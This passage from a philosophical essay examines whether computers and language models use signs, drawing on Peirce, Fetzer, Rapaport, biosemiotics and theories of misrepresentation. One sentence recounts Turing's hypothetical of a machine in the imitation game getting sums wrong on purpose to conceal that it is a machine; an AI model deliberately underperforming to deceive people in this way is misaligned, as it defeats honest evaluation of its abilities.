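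But for Peirce an interpretant is a further sign of *the same object*, and an output need not be one. For the accountant, the tax computer's output stands for the tax due, so it is not an equivalent or more developed sign of the income. Rapaport relied on much the same point when he objected to Fetzer's triangles.

Unlike the tax program, some programs replace a sign with another sign for the same thing. One translates the French word "chat" as "cat", which names the same animal. Another is given "the greatest common divisor of 8 and 6" and prints "2", which names the same number. Rapaport could try to defend the tax program in the same way, by taking its whole input to mean "the tax due on an income of 40,000". But one could do this with any function, and somebody has to read the input that way.

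One of Rapaport's referees objected that going out to eat is not necessarily an interpretant of being hungry, since a person might be going to meet a friend. Rapaport replied that the relation between hunger and eating is not algorithmic, so it is not a case of interpreting a sign. This reply is odd because his working hypothesis is that all cognition is computable, and deciding when to eat is presumably part of cognition. It also makes interpretation depend on algorithms, which are not part of Peirce's definition.

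Another problem is that the argument makes every pocket calculator a sign user. *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005) contains a 1991 debate in which the philosopher Larry Hauser argues that his calculator thinks, because calculating is thinking and his calculator calculates. Rapaport replies that this is true but unexciting if "thinking" means having at least one mental ability. He grants that the calculator connects the numerals on its buttons and display with numbers, in the form of data structures in its wiring. But if "thinking" means having all or most mental abilities, he says, the calculator does not think, because it has no full theory of arithmetic, doesn't know what adding is, and cannot interpret its own output.

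Rapaport could say the same about signs, and allow that a calculator uses them in a minimal sense. Fetzer's second premise would then be false in that sense. But Fetzer could concede this without weakening his argument much, because he was talking about marks that mean something to the machine, and Rapaport agrees that a calculator doesn't understand what it is doing.

The argument would be better if it placed interpretants inside the machine instead of on its screen, as Peirce placed them in the sign user's mind. When Cassie reads that John is rich, the sentence causes it to build nodes that represent the same fact, from which it can draw further conclusions about John. These nodes are much better candidates for interpretants than a tax figure is. But this version depends on how Cassie is organised, so it no longer shows that everything that executes an algorithm is a semiotic system.

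### Private marks for numbers

Goldfain's argument is about marks that a computer makes for itself. When Cassie counts, it generates a new mark at each step, perhaps b4532, then b182, then b9000. The names are arbitrary, but their order matters, and Cassie's network records it. Cassie also links the marks to the public numerals 1, 2 and 3, so people can check its sums. But it can do arithmetic with the private marks alone. It adds by counting onwards, multiplies by repeated addition, and treats subtraction and division as the reverse of these.

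A user who saw b182 without knowing its place in the order would not know that it meant two. Goldfain concludes that the marks stand for something to Cassie. Rapaport emphasises that they also have a history, since Cassie acquired them by perceiving and acting as it counted.

This is a good reply to the complaint that a computer's marks have meaning only for its users, because here the users may not know the meaning. But the privacy of the marks doesn't prove much. Computers constantly create temporary file names that no user reads, and that doesn't make the names mean anything to the computer. Cassie's programmers also know what the ordering is for, even if they don't know which mark will come next.

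The stronger part of the argument concerns what Cassie does with the marks. For Cassie, numbers are positions in a sequence. If a mark has the right position, and Cassie uses it correctly to count, add and compare, it is hard to say what else it would need to be a sign for a number. The order alone would not be enough, since the same sequence could represent the houses in a street. It is a sequence of numbers because Cassie uses it to count collections of objects.

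George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that human arithmetic grows out of bodily activities like collecting objects and moving along a path, and that a computer can't have the necessary experience because its body is mechanical and its representations are rigid. Goldfain answers that computational agents can perform these activities too, and challenges those who disagree to name a test of mathematical understanding that people would pass and such an agent would fail. Even if he is right, numbers are an unusually easy case. A mark for horses needs some connection with horses, which a position in a sequence can't provide.

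### The red light

Rapaport takes his last argument from one of Fetzer's own examples. For people who know the rules of the road, a red light stands for braking, stopping and waiting for green. Fetzer says a red light cannot stand for this to a computer. Rapaport thinks it can, but the computer must use the rules to drive a vehicle as well as store them. IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could store and reason about such information, but he says nobody would claim that Watson understood it. Rapaport points to the autonomous vehicles that succeeded in the Grand Challenge competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and concludes that computers that drive such vehicles can be semiotic systems.

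Those vehicles were not ideal examples, because the 2004 and 2005 competitions took place in the desert and the 2007 event, on mock city streets, used stop signs rather than traffic lights. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's are much better examples, since they now carry passengers through several American cities and stop at red lights.

To respond correctly to a traffic light, a car has to determine from its sensors whether the light is red and whether it applies to the car's own lane. It must then combine this with information about other traffic before it brakes, which is a good deal more than a thermostat does. The internal state that represents "red light for my lane" is a plausible interpretant because the light produces it, it is about the light, and its effect on the car's behaviour depends on what else the car has detected.

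A sceptic could say that the light only triggers the brakes, and that a pigeon could learn to stop at red without knowing any rules. One could test this by seeing what the car does when the rules require something unusual. If it treats a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, for example, its behaviour fits the rules for junctions and not just a link between red and braking. Rapaport's description suggests that the car stores these rules as sentences, but it need not. A neural network might learn them from examples of driving. That would make the car more like Bob, who brakes out of habit, and Fetzer himself explains concepts as habits.

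Rapaport also considers the objection that a computer can't compute being embedded in the world. He replies that the vehicles must store what their sensors detect before they can compute with it, and that their driving is the output of computational processes. Both points are true, but they make it harder to see why Watson fails. If meaning for an agent depends only on its internal marks, driving can matter only because it adds more marks, such as sensor readings and commands to the brakes. A program in a perfect driving simulator could have the same marks, so red lights would mean just as much to it, even though it had never encountered one.

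Rapaport accepts this consequence. He says that an agent that falsely believed it was in a real environment would be in the same situation as one that really was, because both have to internalise their surroundings. But many people will find the driverless car convincing because it stops at real lights in real traffic. They can agree with Rapaport that the car uses signs, but their reason is incompatible with internalism.

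## Views in between: sign processes without full minds

Fetzer and Rapaport disagree about whether computers use signs, but other writers think a machine can have part of what a sign user has. Several of them would accept that a machine could have some sort of mind and still reject strong AI, which Searle defined as the claim that the right program is enough for a mind.

### Peirce's logical machines

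Peirce's *Logical Machines* (1887) examines two devices that derived conclusions from premises, one by the English logician William Stanley Jevons and the other by Peirce's former student Allan Marquand. Peirce thought such machines worked on a simple principle. To make a machine infer "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C", we build it so that event A in the machine causes event B, and B causes C. A then leads to C, although nobody connected those two directly. Peirce says that people do "substantially the same thing" when they reason, because they construct an image under certain conditions and observe the result.

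On this account, the machine works because the relations among its parts match the relations in the subject matter, much as an icon resembles its object. This match explains why people can rely on the machine's conclusions, but it doesn't settle what A stands for, which is the problem Fetzer raised about marks. Peirce also set a very low standard for reasoning machines, concluding that every machine is one, including the chemist's distilling vessels.

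Peirce pointed out that neither device really gave the conclusion. If the user entered "All A is B" and "All B is C", Marquand's machine listed every combination of letters that the premises allowed, and the user had to find "All A is C" in the list.

Peirce thought all machines had two "inherent impotencies". The first is a lack of initiative, since a machine can't find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. He asked how a machine could find its way through a geometrical proof with 70 or 80 steps, even though each step is simple. He didn't regard this lack as a defect, because we want a machine to do our business and not its own. The second is a fixed capacity. The machines of his time handled only four letters, while a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can always go on to something more complicated.

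General-purpose computers have largely removed the limit on capacity, and programs now find proofs much longer than the one Peirce had in mind. People still set most of the problems, but that may reflect what they want from computers more than what computers could do.

Peirce's undated later manuscript *Reasoning and Instinct* contains a better test. Peirce imagines a machine that grinds out all the known theorems of arithmetic. He thinks it would be wasteful to deny that it reasons merely because it isn't conscious or works differently from a mind. But someone who applies a rule of arithmetic without knowing the reason for it is following a fixed method, and will go "hopelessly astray" if the rule doesn't suit the case. A machine with a fixed method is in the same position, even if all its conclusions are correct. To be a reasoning machine in the strict sense, it would have to improve itself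 if it had any defect.

Peirce found some of this self-criticism in animals, so he saw fine gradations between instinct and reason. In 1857, for example, the palm-swifts of Jamaica gave up living in palms after the wind blew down one of their favourite trees, and took over the swallows' nests at a public building. Peirce's test is close to Rapaport's distinction between computing a greatest common divisor and understanding one. It is also compatible with strong AI, because it doesn't exclude a program that examines and revises its own methods.

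Peirce used the term "quasi-mind" for an interpreter that need not be a person. In 1906 he wrote that thought has no necessary connection with a brain and appears in the work of bees and crystals. He added that signs require at least two quasi-minds, one to utter the sign and one to interpret it, though both may belong to a single thinker. This broader conception explains why he said two years later that he had put "upon a person" into his definition of a sign only as a concession to his readers. If a crystal can be a quasi-mind, a computer could be one too, but then being a quasi-mind is poor evidence of having a mind.

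### Did Peirce agree with Searle?

In *Peirce, Searle, and the Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Steven Ravett Brown argues that Peirce and Searle reach very similar conclusions about digital computers for different reasons. Searle separates syntax from semantics and says computers have only syntax. As Brown reads him, Peirce would not accept this separation and instead distinguishes kinds of thinking.

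Peirce illustrates three kinds of inference with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, it follows by deduction that these beans are white. If these beans are from the bag and are white, we may infer by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. If all the beans in the bag are white, and we find some white beans nearby, we may form the hypothesis that they came from the bag. Brown says that for Peirce only the routine part of deduction is simple enough for a machine. The best hypotheses introduce an idea that is not in the data, and the thinker needs self-control to form and criticise them.

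The two conclusions are less similar than Brown suggests. Searle's objection applies to every possible program, while Peirce's applies only to machines with fixed methods. A program that revised its methods would at least partly meet Peirce's objection, but not Searle's. Brown recognizes that self-correction isn't enough, because a thermostat corrects itself too. He also considers the objection that a learning program's rules for learning are fixed, and notes that defenders of AI can answer that physiology constrains animals in the same way.

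Brown adds an argument of his own. A device that can only go through one sequence of states has no mind. Give it a second sequence, so that a red light starts one and a green light starts the other, and we have merely put two mindless devices together. However many sequences we add, a mind never appears. As Brown recognises, this fails if each addition changes how the existing parts behave, and he accepts that a computer program might work like that. (Without this exception, one could use the same argument to show that no collection of neurons has a mind.)

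Brown thinks a mind might be possible in an analog machine, whose physical parts vary continuously and share some structure with what they represent, as lengths on a slide rule do with quantities. But the machine would have a mind partly because of what it was made of and how its parts varied. His proposal therefore conflicts with strong AI, although he is optimistic about machine minds.

### Mild AI and the demand for independence

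Fetzer says computers lack the ground relation, which ties a sign to what it stands for. Whobrey (2001), in *Machine mentality and the nature of the ground relation*, starts from Fetzer's conception of minds as semiotic systems but re-examines how a machine might implement Peirce's three-way relation. He considers the dispositions that would underlie it and the levels of organisation they would span. He proposes "mild AI", the view that a machine may be capable of a form of mentality, though not necessarily a human one.

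Levels matter because a whole system can have a disposition that none of its parts has. A driverless car is disposed to stop at red lights, but no transistor in it is. If grounds are dispositions of this sort, Fetzer will not find them by looking at individual marks. Mild AI is compatible with strong AI but does not imply it, since a machine could have some mentality because of its physical dispositions and not just because of its program. Whobrey concludes that mild AI seems the direction to pursue if a digital machine can replicate non-human mentality and not merely simulate it.

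Konderak (2015), in *On a Cognitive Model of Semiosis*, is more confident. He thinks Fetzer's negative answer depends on "excessive requirements", but he also argues that some existing systems meet them. His main requirement is that a system must interpret signs because of its knowledge and aims, not because a programmer supplied the interpretation. He illustrates interpretation with a Woody Allen joke about a man who takes a speed-reading course, reads *War and Peace* in twenty minutes and reports that it involves Russia. The man has picked out one respect in which the book stands for its subject. Konderak asks whether a machine could do this for itself.

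Konderak's example is an agent built on SNePS, the system behind Rapaport's Cassie. When the agent reads "Russia is a big country", the word "Russia" is the sign, a node for Russia is the object, and the part of the network around that node is the interpretant. The agent uses only as much of the network as its current task needs, and Konderak treats this as selecting the respect in which the sign stands for its object. The agent's interpretations also depend on its history. If it later reads about "the country that *War and Peace* is about", it will connect the phrase with its existing node only if it already knows that the novel is about Russia. Otherwise it will build a new node.

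The weak point is the object, since Russia is a country and not a node. Peirce distinguished the object as the sign represents it from the object as it is independently of the sign. Konderak's node could at best be the first of these, and something still has to connect it with the country itself.

Konderak suggests that this connection can come later. Suppose a scientist makes an exact physical copy of you. He says the copy's words refer to nothing at first, because the scientist put them there, but begin to refer after the copy has dealt with the world for a while. If we accept this, we have no good reason to deny that symbols a programmer put into a machine can acquire a meaning for the machine. This seems right, as long as the machine really interacts with things.

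A program can't be required to be completely independent of its programmer, though. Konderak acknowledges that a programmer chose the structure of SNePS networks and gave the agent some of its first symbols. People also owe much of their mental equipment to evolution and their teachers. The important question is whether later experience can change what the signs do in the system. Konderak's view is compatible with strong AI, more so than his example of the copy suggests, because he considers it less important whether symbols are connected to external things. He can even imagine sign-using agents that live in a world of their dreams.

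### Nöth's matter of degree

The German semiotician Winfried Nöth thinks the yes-or-no question is badly framed. In *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded* (2008), he follows Peirce's doctrine of synechism, which replaces sharp divisions, such as the one between mind and matter, with continuity. He therefore asks how far a machine takes part in semiosis, the process in which a sign produces an interpretant.

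In one passage that Nöth discusses, Peirce seems to deny that machines take part in semiosis. He says that when a thermometer controls a heating and cooling apparatus, we speak of "automatic regulation" and not of the action of a sign. A Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns automatically, works only with a "quasi-sign". Nöth explains this by Peirce's distinction between efficient and final causes. An efficient cause produces its effect by immediate compulsion, as when one billiard ball moves another. A final cause is a general result that a process tends towards and may reach by various means. Genuine semiosis needs final causation, so machines that work by efficient causation alone have only "quasi-semiosis".

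Genuine semiosis still needs efficient causes. Peirce pointed out that an idea can't reach anyone unless it sets some air vibrating or a printing press in motion. He even said that his faculty of discussion was located in his inkstand as much as in his brain, since he couldn't continue without either. On Nöth's reading, neurons are only efficient causes of our ideas. If so, the fact that each step in a computer physically causes the next doesn't show that the computer has no signs.

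Nöth argues that the man in Searle's Chinese room can't interpret the Chinese characters as symbols because he lacks what Peirce called "collateral observation", or previous acquaintance with what a sign denotes. But Nöth says the man does use an icon when he matches a character with one on a card, and indices when he rearranges characters by following instructions. He concludes that computers also handle icons and indices, although these refer only to states of the machine or its input.

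That is convincing for the man, who recognises that two characters are alike, but less convincing for a computer, in which one pattern of voltages may simply trigger a circuit when it matches another. By Nöth's standard this is efficient causation, so he should call it quasi-semiosis.

He is more hopeful about machines whose input does not completely determine their output, such as robots that learn by trial and error, and sees "rudiments of semiosis" in them. But indeterminism is weak evidence of semiosis, because a random number generator can make a machine unpredictable without giving it any purpose. A satellite navigation program can be fully deterministic and still find a new way to the same destination after each wrong turn. This flexibility is characteristic of a final cause, although the driver chooses the destination. Learning matters more than unpredictability because it can change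 a system's goals as well as its methods.

Some of Nöth's evidence is out of date. He wrote that computers were far from producing new jokes because they handled ambiguity so badly, but language models can now handle ambiguity and produce new jokes. His requirement of acquaintance with objects is still relevant. He quotes an 1887 letter in which Peirce says that reasoning "needs the cooperation of the eyes and the hands", and he thinks machines will fall short of full human reasoning as long as they have no access to their surroundings. Nöth's view therefore allows machines to become more like minds, but it conflicts with the claim that a program alone could make them so.

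### Must a sign user be alive?

Biosemiotics, the study of sign processes in living things, offers life as a definite dividing line. The Danish biologist Jesper Hoffmeyer held that the whole living world is a world of signs, and many biosemioticians believe that only living things interpret signs. They can't easily cite Peirce in support, because he saw thought at work in crystals too. Nöth reports that Peirce scholars disagree about whether semiosis begins with life or earlier.

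The argument for this boundary starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. A bacterium that finds no food dies, so the sugar in the water matters to it. The temperature of a room matters to the people in it, but not to the thermostat. This fills a gap in Fetzer's theory, which didn't explain why a cell that swims towards light uses a sign but a robot that rolls towards a lamp does not.

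The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon has looked for the simplest thing that could interpret a sign. He imagines a set of chemical reactions that produces a shell around itself. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and repair it. If the molecules the reactions use also stick to the shell and weaken it, the shell will tend to open where there is material to rebuild it. For Deacon, the molecules on the shell can be a sign of favourable surroundings, because the system's survival depends on how it responds to them.

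Other versions emphasise the body or creativity. In *AI*, Walsh Matthews and Danesi (2019) draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species filters information according to its own bodily plan and so lives in its own world. They say a computer's plan is its program, which people made and which is not grounded in a body. They also describe Søren Brier's cybersemiotics, which studies sign processes in humans, animals and machines together but treats human semiosis as unique because it organises itself creatively. This claim is narrower than Hoffmeyer's because it sets people apart from machines without making life a condition for every sign.

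A common objection is that the biosemiotic view excludes computers by definition. If "interpreting" means responding in a way that serves one's own survival, laptops don't interpret anything, but Rapaport could accept this and choose another word for what Cassie does. Deacon's example makes it plausible that self-maintenance can be enough for a very simple kind of interpretation. To exclude computers, he would have to show that it is necessary for every kind, including those that don't help the interpreter survive, such as understanding a proof about prime numbers. Biosemioticians can reply that something has to make signs matter to the system that uses them, and ask their opponents what else could. The question is fair, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could.

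The biosemiotician Claus Emmeche raises a different objection, that AI treats representation as a fixed link between a symbol and a thing, while real interpretation is open-ended. Konderak replies that this describes outdated programs. His agent, Cassie, keeps adding and removing nodes, and each change can affect what the other nodes mean. This answers Emmeche's objection but not the argument from survival, because Cassie has nothing to lose if it misreads a sentence.

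Of the positions considered here, the biosemiotic one is the clearest denial of strong AI, because no program can make an ordinary computer rebuild itself. But the position doesn't rule out artificial minds, since Deacon's argument would also apply to an artificial system that maintained itself as his imaginary one does.

### Language models and their readers

Language models have made it harder to say who or what interprets the signs. In *Not Minds, but Signs*, Picca (2025) argues that the human reader does. On this view, the model has no access to the objects its words refer to. It recombines signs according to how likely they are to occur together, and the results become meaningful when people interpret them. Picca compares models with the printing press and the encyclopedia, which changed how knowledge circulated without thinking, but adds that models rearrange what they pass on. If someone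 asks for Nietzsche's idea of eternal recurrence in the style of a stand-up comedian, the wording of the request, the model and the user's reading all help shape the answer's meaning.

In *The Semiotic Channel Principle* (2025), Davide Picca of the University of Lausanne also proposes a way to measure this. He calls models "stochastic semiotic engines" and measures the richness of their output by its entropy, which is higher when the messages are more varied and less predictable. He measures how well people can decipher the output by the mutual information between the messages and their interpretations. This is H(M) − H(M|R), the uncertainty about which message the model sent minus the uncertainty that remains once we know how readers interpreted it. If readers give every message the same interpretation, the result is zero, however rich the messages are. The measure could be useful for comparing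 models, but it can't show whether a model interprets anything, because it includes only the readers' interpretations.

Picca is right that a text needs a reader, but letters between people need readers too, and we don't conclude that their writers understood nothing. The comparison with a printing press also leaves out that a model has to respond differently to "explain this as a comedian" and "explain this as a lawyer", whereas a press prints whatever is on the plate. A model working as a programming agent can read an error message and correct the faulty line before any person has read anything.

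In *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025) use the same theory of signs. They treat the prompt as a sign and the model as its interpreter. In their account, the first interpretant includes both the model's processing and its answer, and the answer then becomes a new sign for the user. They say that the model interprets by statistical pattern matching, without conscious understanding, but can still take part in semiosis.

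Their account avoids a difficulty in Rapaport's claim that outputs are interpretants, which is that the tax computer's output was not a sign of the same thing as its input. When someone asks a model to summarise the moon's effect on the tides, the answer is about the same thing as the question and usually says more about it, as Peirce wanted an interpretant to do. The answer is clearly an interpretant for the user who reads it, but whether it is one for the model depends on what connects the model's internal states with the moon.

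Levin (2026), in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science*, thinks there is a causal connection between how people use a word and how a model represents it. A model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which gives the word a position in a space of many dimensions. Training sets the position of "king" according to how often people have used it near words like "throne" and "crown". Levin therefore calls the position an index, like a weathercock. He concedes that the causation is statistical and much less direct than the wind turning a weathercock, but argues that in both cases a real process, not an arbitrary convention, fixed the sign's position.

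The process is real, but it starts from what people wrote. The position of "king" is most directly an index of how people use the word, and kings affected it only by affecting the writers. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposing view. It argues that a model handles the quoted words "Paris is the capital of France" but never gets from them to Paris, and that the patterns it learns are only shadows of meaningful human language. This may be too strict, since most people also know about medieval kings only from what others wrote, although they have met people and perhaps seen a crown.

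These accounts differ in what they imply for strong AI. Picca denies that models have minds, but his claim that readers give texts their meaning would be just as true if models did have minds. The account by Thellefsen and colleagues is compatible with strong AI but gives it little support, because they separate interpreting from understanding. Levin's causal index would not be enough for a mind either, since a weathercock also has a causal index.

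*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) describes the language model as a "techno-semiotic machine", neither a mind nor an inert instrument. On this account, the model's outputs make sense because they reactivate regularities that people have built up through a long history of using signs. If so, it is a mistake to look for meaning in the program alone, as proponents of strong AI do. But the paper also holds that human thought grew out of writing, tools and other shared practices, and that no isolated mind generates meaning. If that is right, critics of strong AI can't simply contrast a machine that borrows its meanings with a person who produces them alone.

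## The capacity to make mistakes as a test for mind

A test for sign use that works regardless of what a thing is made of would make disputes about crystals, cars and language models easier to settle. Fetzer proposes such a test in *Evolving consciousness*, his chapter in Liz Swan's collection *Origins of Mind* (2013). His general criterion of mentality is "the capacity to make a mistake".

### From mistakes to minds

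Fetzer's reason is partly a play on words. He writes "mis-take" with a hyphen, because anything that mis-takes one thing for another must be able to take things to stand for other things in the first place. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. To make a mistake is to take something to stand for what it does not stand for.
2. Anything that takes one thing to stand for another, rightly or wrongly, is using a sign.
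3. Anything that uses signs has a mind.
4. So anything that can make a mistake has a mind.

The third step is Fetzer's definition of a mind. The first two fit his example of the dog that barks at a bush in the wind. If the bush affected the dog only as a gust affects a door, the barking would have a cause but would not be a mistake. It is a mistake because the dog took the bush for a stranger. Mistakes are also, in one respect, better evidence of a mind than successes are. We can explain the dog's barking at a real stranger by the stranger's presence, but to explain its barking at a bush we have to refer to how the dog interpreted the bush.

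Fetzer's argument covers only mis-takes, errors in which a system takes something for something else. Oderberg's *What is life?* (2025) uses a broader notion of mistake. Its examples include a dog that forgets where he buried his bone and a frog that darts its tongue at an insect a millisecond too late. The frog may have taken the insect for what it was and still missed. Oderberg uses this broader notion to develop a remark by the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem, "life is what is capable of error", into a practical test for life rather than mind.

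The two tests nearly coincide for very simple organisms. Fetzer mentions the bacterium *E. coli*, which moves towards twelve chemicals and away from eight others. Some chemicals attract it although it can't use them as food. If swimming towards one of these is a mistake in Fetzer's sense, a bacterium has a mind. He might accept that, since he thinks minds began with cells that swam towards the light.

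It is less clear how strong the criterion is supposed to be. Fetzer distinguishes it from his definition of mentality, the ability to use signs. The definition tells us what a mind is, and the criterion helps us find one. He also gives each kind of mind a criterion of its own, such as Pavlovian conditioning for minds that can use indices, and calls these criteria evidential indicators. This suggests that the capacity to make mistakes is only good evidence of a mind. But if his argument works, the capacity is sufficient for one. And in his chapter in Floridi's guide, Fetzer uses it to separate people from computers, as if it were necessary too. He lists human beings as capable of mistakes, and digital computers as subject to malfunction but incapable of mistakes. (Turing machines, being abstract, can do neither.)

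The argument doesn't show that a sign user must be able to make mistakes, because a being that always used signs correctly would still be using signs. That matters little in practice, since any finite sign user can presumably go wrong. A more serious problem is that Fetzer's use of the test to support his view of computers is circular. Computers print false statements all the time, but he doesn't count these as mistakes because he already thinks that a computer's marks stand for nothing to it.

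The test is useful only if we can spot mistakes without first assuming whether the system uses signs. Biologists seem to have a way of doing this for animals. Fetzer describes the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call sends them up into the trees, away from predators on the ground, and another sends them under the bushes, away from predators in the air. Young vervets sometimes give the eagle call when they see a pigeon or a falling leaf. An observer can tell this is a mistake from what usually prompts the call and how the response protects the monkeys. The same approach might work for machines if we can say what their states are for.

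### Malfunctions and false conclusions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something other than what its designers intended. Abstract machines can't have faults, so they never make errors of this kind. An error of conclusion occurs when a machine produces a falsehood, and Turing saw no reason why machines couldn't do that. A machine might type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or it might draw general conclusions from experience, which any method will occasionally get wrong.

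Errors of functioning are malfunctions, but errors of conclusion are not necessarily mistakes in Fetzer's sense. Turing says errors of conclusion can arise only when "some meaning is attached to the output signals", but he doesn't say who has to attach it. If a human reader can attach the meaning, Fetzer can agree that computers make errors of conclusion every day. Turing also describes a false answer that is clearly not a mistake. In his imitation game, a machine that has to pass for a person might get sums wrong on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it is a machine.

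The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended, not on the machine alone. Most designers would call a slipping gear a malfunction. But a designer could have built the same machine to make use of the slipping, and then the same movement would be correct.

Kripke raised a similar problem about people. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. The fact that they would answer 125 if asked for 68 plus 57 doesn't show that they mean addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If they meant whatever rule fits the answers they are disposed to give, even these mistakes would count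 as right answers.

This is a problem for Fetzer, who identifies the meaning of a sign with everything its user might do in its presence. The dog is disposed to bark at that bush on windy nights, so barking is part of what the shape means to it, and it is no longer clear that the dog has made a mistake. Resemblance doesn't help much, since the shape looks like a stranger but even more like a bush. Fetzer's best defence is probably that the dog is also disposed to stop barking when it gets closer and smells only leaves. If some of its dispositions correct others, its own behaviour gives us a reason to count the barking as the error. But Fetzer would have to add this distinction between dispositions to his theory, which currently counts them all equally as part of the meaning.

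### Four test cases

Suppose someone puts a lamp beside a thermostat. The lamp warms the air around the sensor to 24 degrees, so the thermostat leaves the boiler off, although the rest of the room is at 15. The thermostat is working properly, and the sensor measures the air around it correctly. Still, the householder may complain that the thermostat "thinks" the room is warm. Fetzer groups thermostats with litmus paper, as things that are sensitive to stimuli but have no minds, so he has to say that the thermostat made no mistake.

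That is a sensible verdict, but the thermostat's case is a lot like the dog's. In both, an unusual cause produced a state that usually has a different cause, and the wrong behaviour followed. The main difference is where the standard comes from. The thermostat's reading is wrong only because the householder wanted it to track the temperature of the room. Someone who wanted to protect a plant on the same shelf would not consider the reading wrong.

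A calculator with a bug gives wrong answers for a different reason. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it divided some numbers incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382, because a table in the chip lacked a few entries. Each chip did what its circuits made it do, so whether this was an error of functioning depends on whether "what its designers intended" refers to the circuits they laid out or to the division they wanted. Either way, it was the engineers who made the mistake, by thinking the table was complete. The wrong quotient is an error of conclusion for anyone who reads it, but the chip handles it like a correct one, and nothing that happens later changes how the chip divides.

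A chess program that loses is harder to dismiss. Rapaport points out that such a program can't examine every possible continuation, so it will sometimes choose a bad move, yet it runs just as it does when it chooses a good one. The bad move comes from a heuristic, not a fault or bug. Rapaport describes a heuristic as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is near enough to the one we want. For instance, the program might find the move that wins the most pieces within the next eight moves, when the real problem is to find one that wins the game.

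The program made no mistake on the problem it solves exactly, but if we judge it by the problem of winning, it took a lost position for a won one. People chose the goal of winning, just as the householder chose what the thermostat should track. But the program's rating of a position guides its choice of move, and as it searches further, it replaces its earlier ratings with better ones. If it rates a position as winning and finds three moves later that it will lose its queen, it changes the rating without anybody pointing out the error. Rapaport also mentions machines that work entirely by trial and error. They keep revising their answers, and only the last one counts.

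Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that an experimenter moves past them. A frog that swallows a pellet seems to have mistaken it for a fly. Nobody designed the frog to catch flies, so if this is a mistake, the standard that makes it one must come from something other than a designer's intentions. But we could also say that the frog's eyes correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing. On that description, the frog was right about the pellet, even though the pellet was poor food.

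### What makes a state false?

The frog is a standard example in the philosophy of representation, where explaining error is a central problem. Fred Dretske's early theory, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was that a state gets its content from the information it carries about the world. Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* explains why theories of this type have trouble with error. Suppose an internal state represents whatever reliably causes it. If cows cause it, it represents cows. But if horses on dark nights also cause it, it seems to represent "cow or horse on a dark night", and having that state in response to such a horse is no longer an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

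Fodor's solution was that horses cause the state only because cows do, and not the other way round. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that acts on a cell by mimicking one of the body's own chemical messengers. The poison can trigger the cell only because the messenger can, so the dependence is one-sided in the same way, but the cell responds harmfully without misrepresenting anything.

Dretske later held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. His essay *Misrepresentation* (1986) describes marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, the magnets guide them up into that water, and they die. Dretske thought that nothing about such simple creatures settles whether they have misrepresented where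 the safe water is or correctly detected magnetic north. But if an animal can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones, no fixed list of sensations covers everything that can produce its internal state, so it is more reasonable to say that the state is about the thing itself. By this standard, the dog, which can use its eyes, ears and nose and learn new cues, is a much clearer case than the frog.

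Ruth Millikan looks instead at what a signal does for whatever uses it. As Mann and Pain (2021) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, her theory applies to a sender and a receiver that have adapted to each other, such as a honeybee that dances to direct other bees to food and the bees that follow the dance. The dance is true if the food is where the dance indicates, because the other bees need this to find the food. In the frog, the receiver is whatever controls snapping and swallowing, which have helped frogs survive only when the signal coincided with food. The signal is therefore false when the pellet triggers it, however small and dark the pellet is.

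Millikan can say that the frog is wrong without mentioning a designer. But artefacts can produce false signals too. Mann and Pain describe car headlights that come on when a sensor detects that the light has dropped below a certain level. The signal can be a false positive or a false negative, and its function explains why. If Fetzer's criterion required only falsehood, the headlights would meet it.

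Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that signals like these only guide a response, and do not represent things as being one way or another. Mann and Pain reply that a signal with the function of matching some state of affairs can fail to match it, and that this is enough for truth and falsity, so Millikan doesn't also have to show that the signal presents its object in a particular way. On their account, a bee's dance could be false even if no bee had mistaken one thing for another. This is a good defence of Millikan, but it is less useful to Fetzer, because taking a bush *as a stranger* does seem to involve representing it in a particular way.

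Bickhard objects that all these standards are outside the system. A frog knows nothing about the evolution of its species, so only an observer can use that history to tell that the frog has swallowed a pellet by mistake. Bickhard therefore requires that a system be able to detect its own errors. In his theory, the most basic representations are indications of what the system can do and what will result. A frog's state might indicate that it can flick its tongue and eat, and that this will leave it in a certain internal condition. If the frog doesn't end up in that condition, something it presupposed about its surroundings was false, and this failure can affect what it does next. The frog can therefore detect the error without a second, more accurate picture of the pellet to compare with the first.

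Toads can learn from such failures. In experiments that Jane Van Zandt Brower and colleagues published in 1960, toads that had been stung by bumblebees later refused to eat both bumblebees and harmless robber flies that looked like them. A stung toad that refuses a robber fly because it looks like a bumblebee is a better example of a mistake than a frog that snaps at everything.

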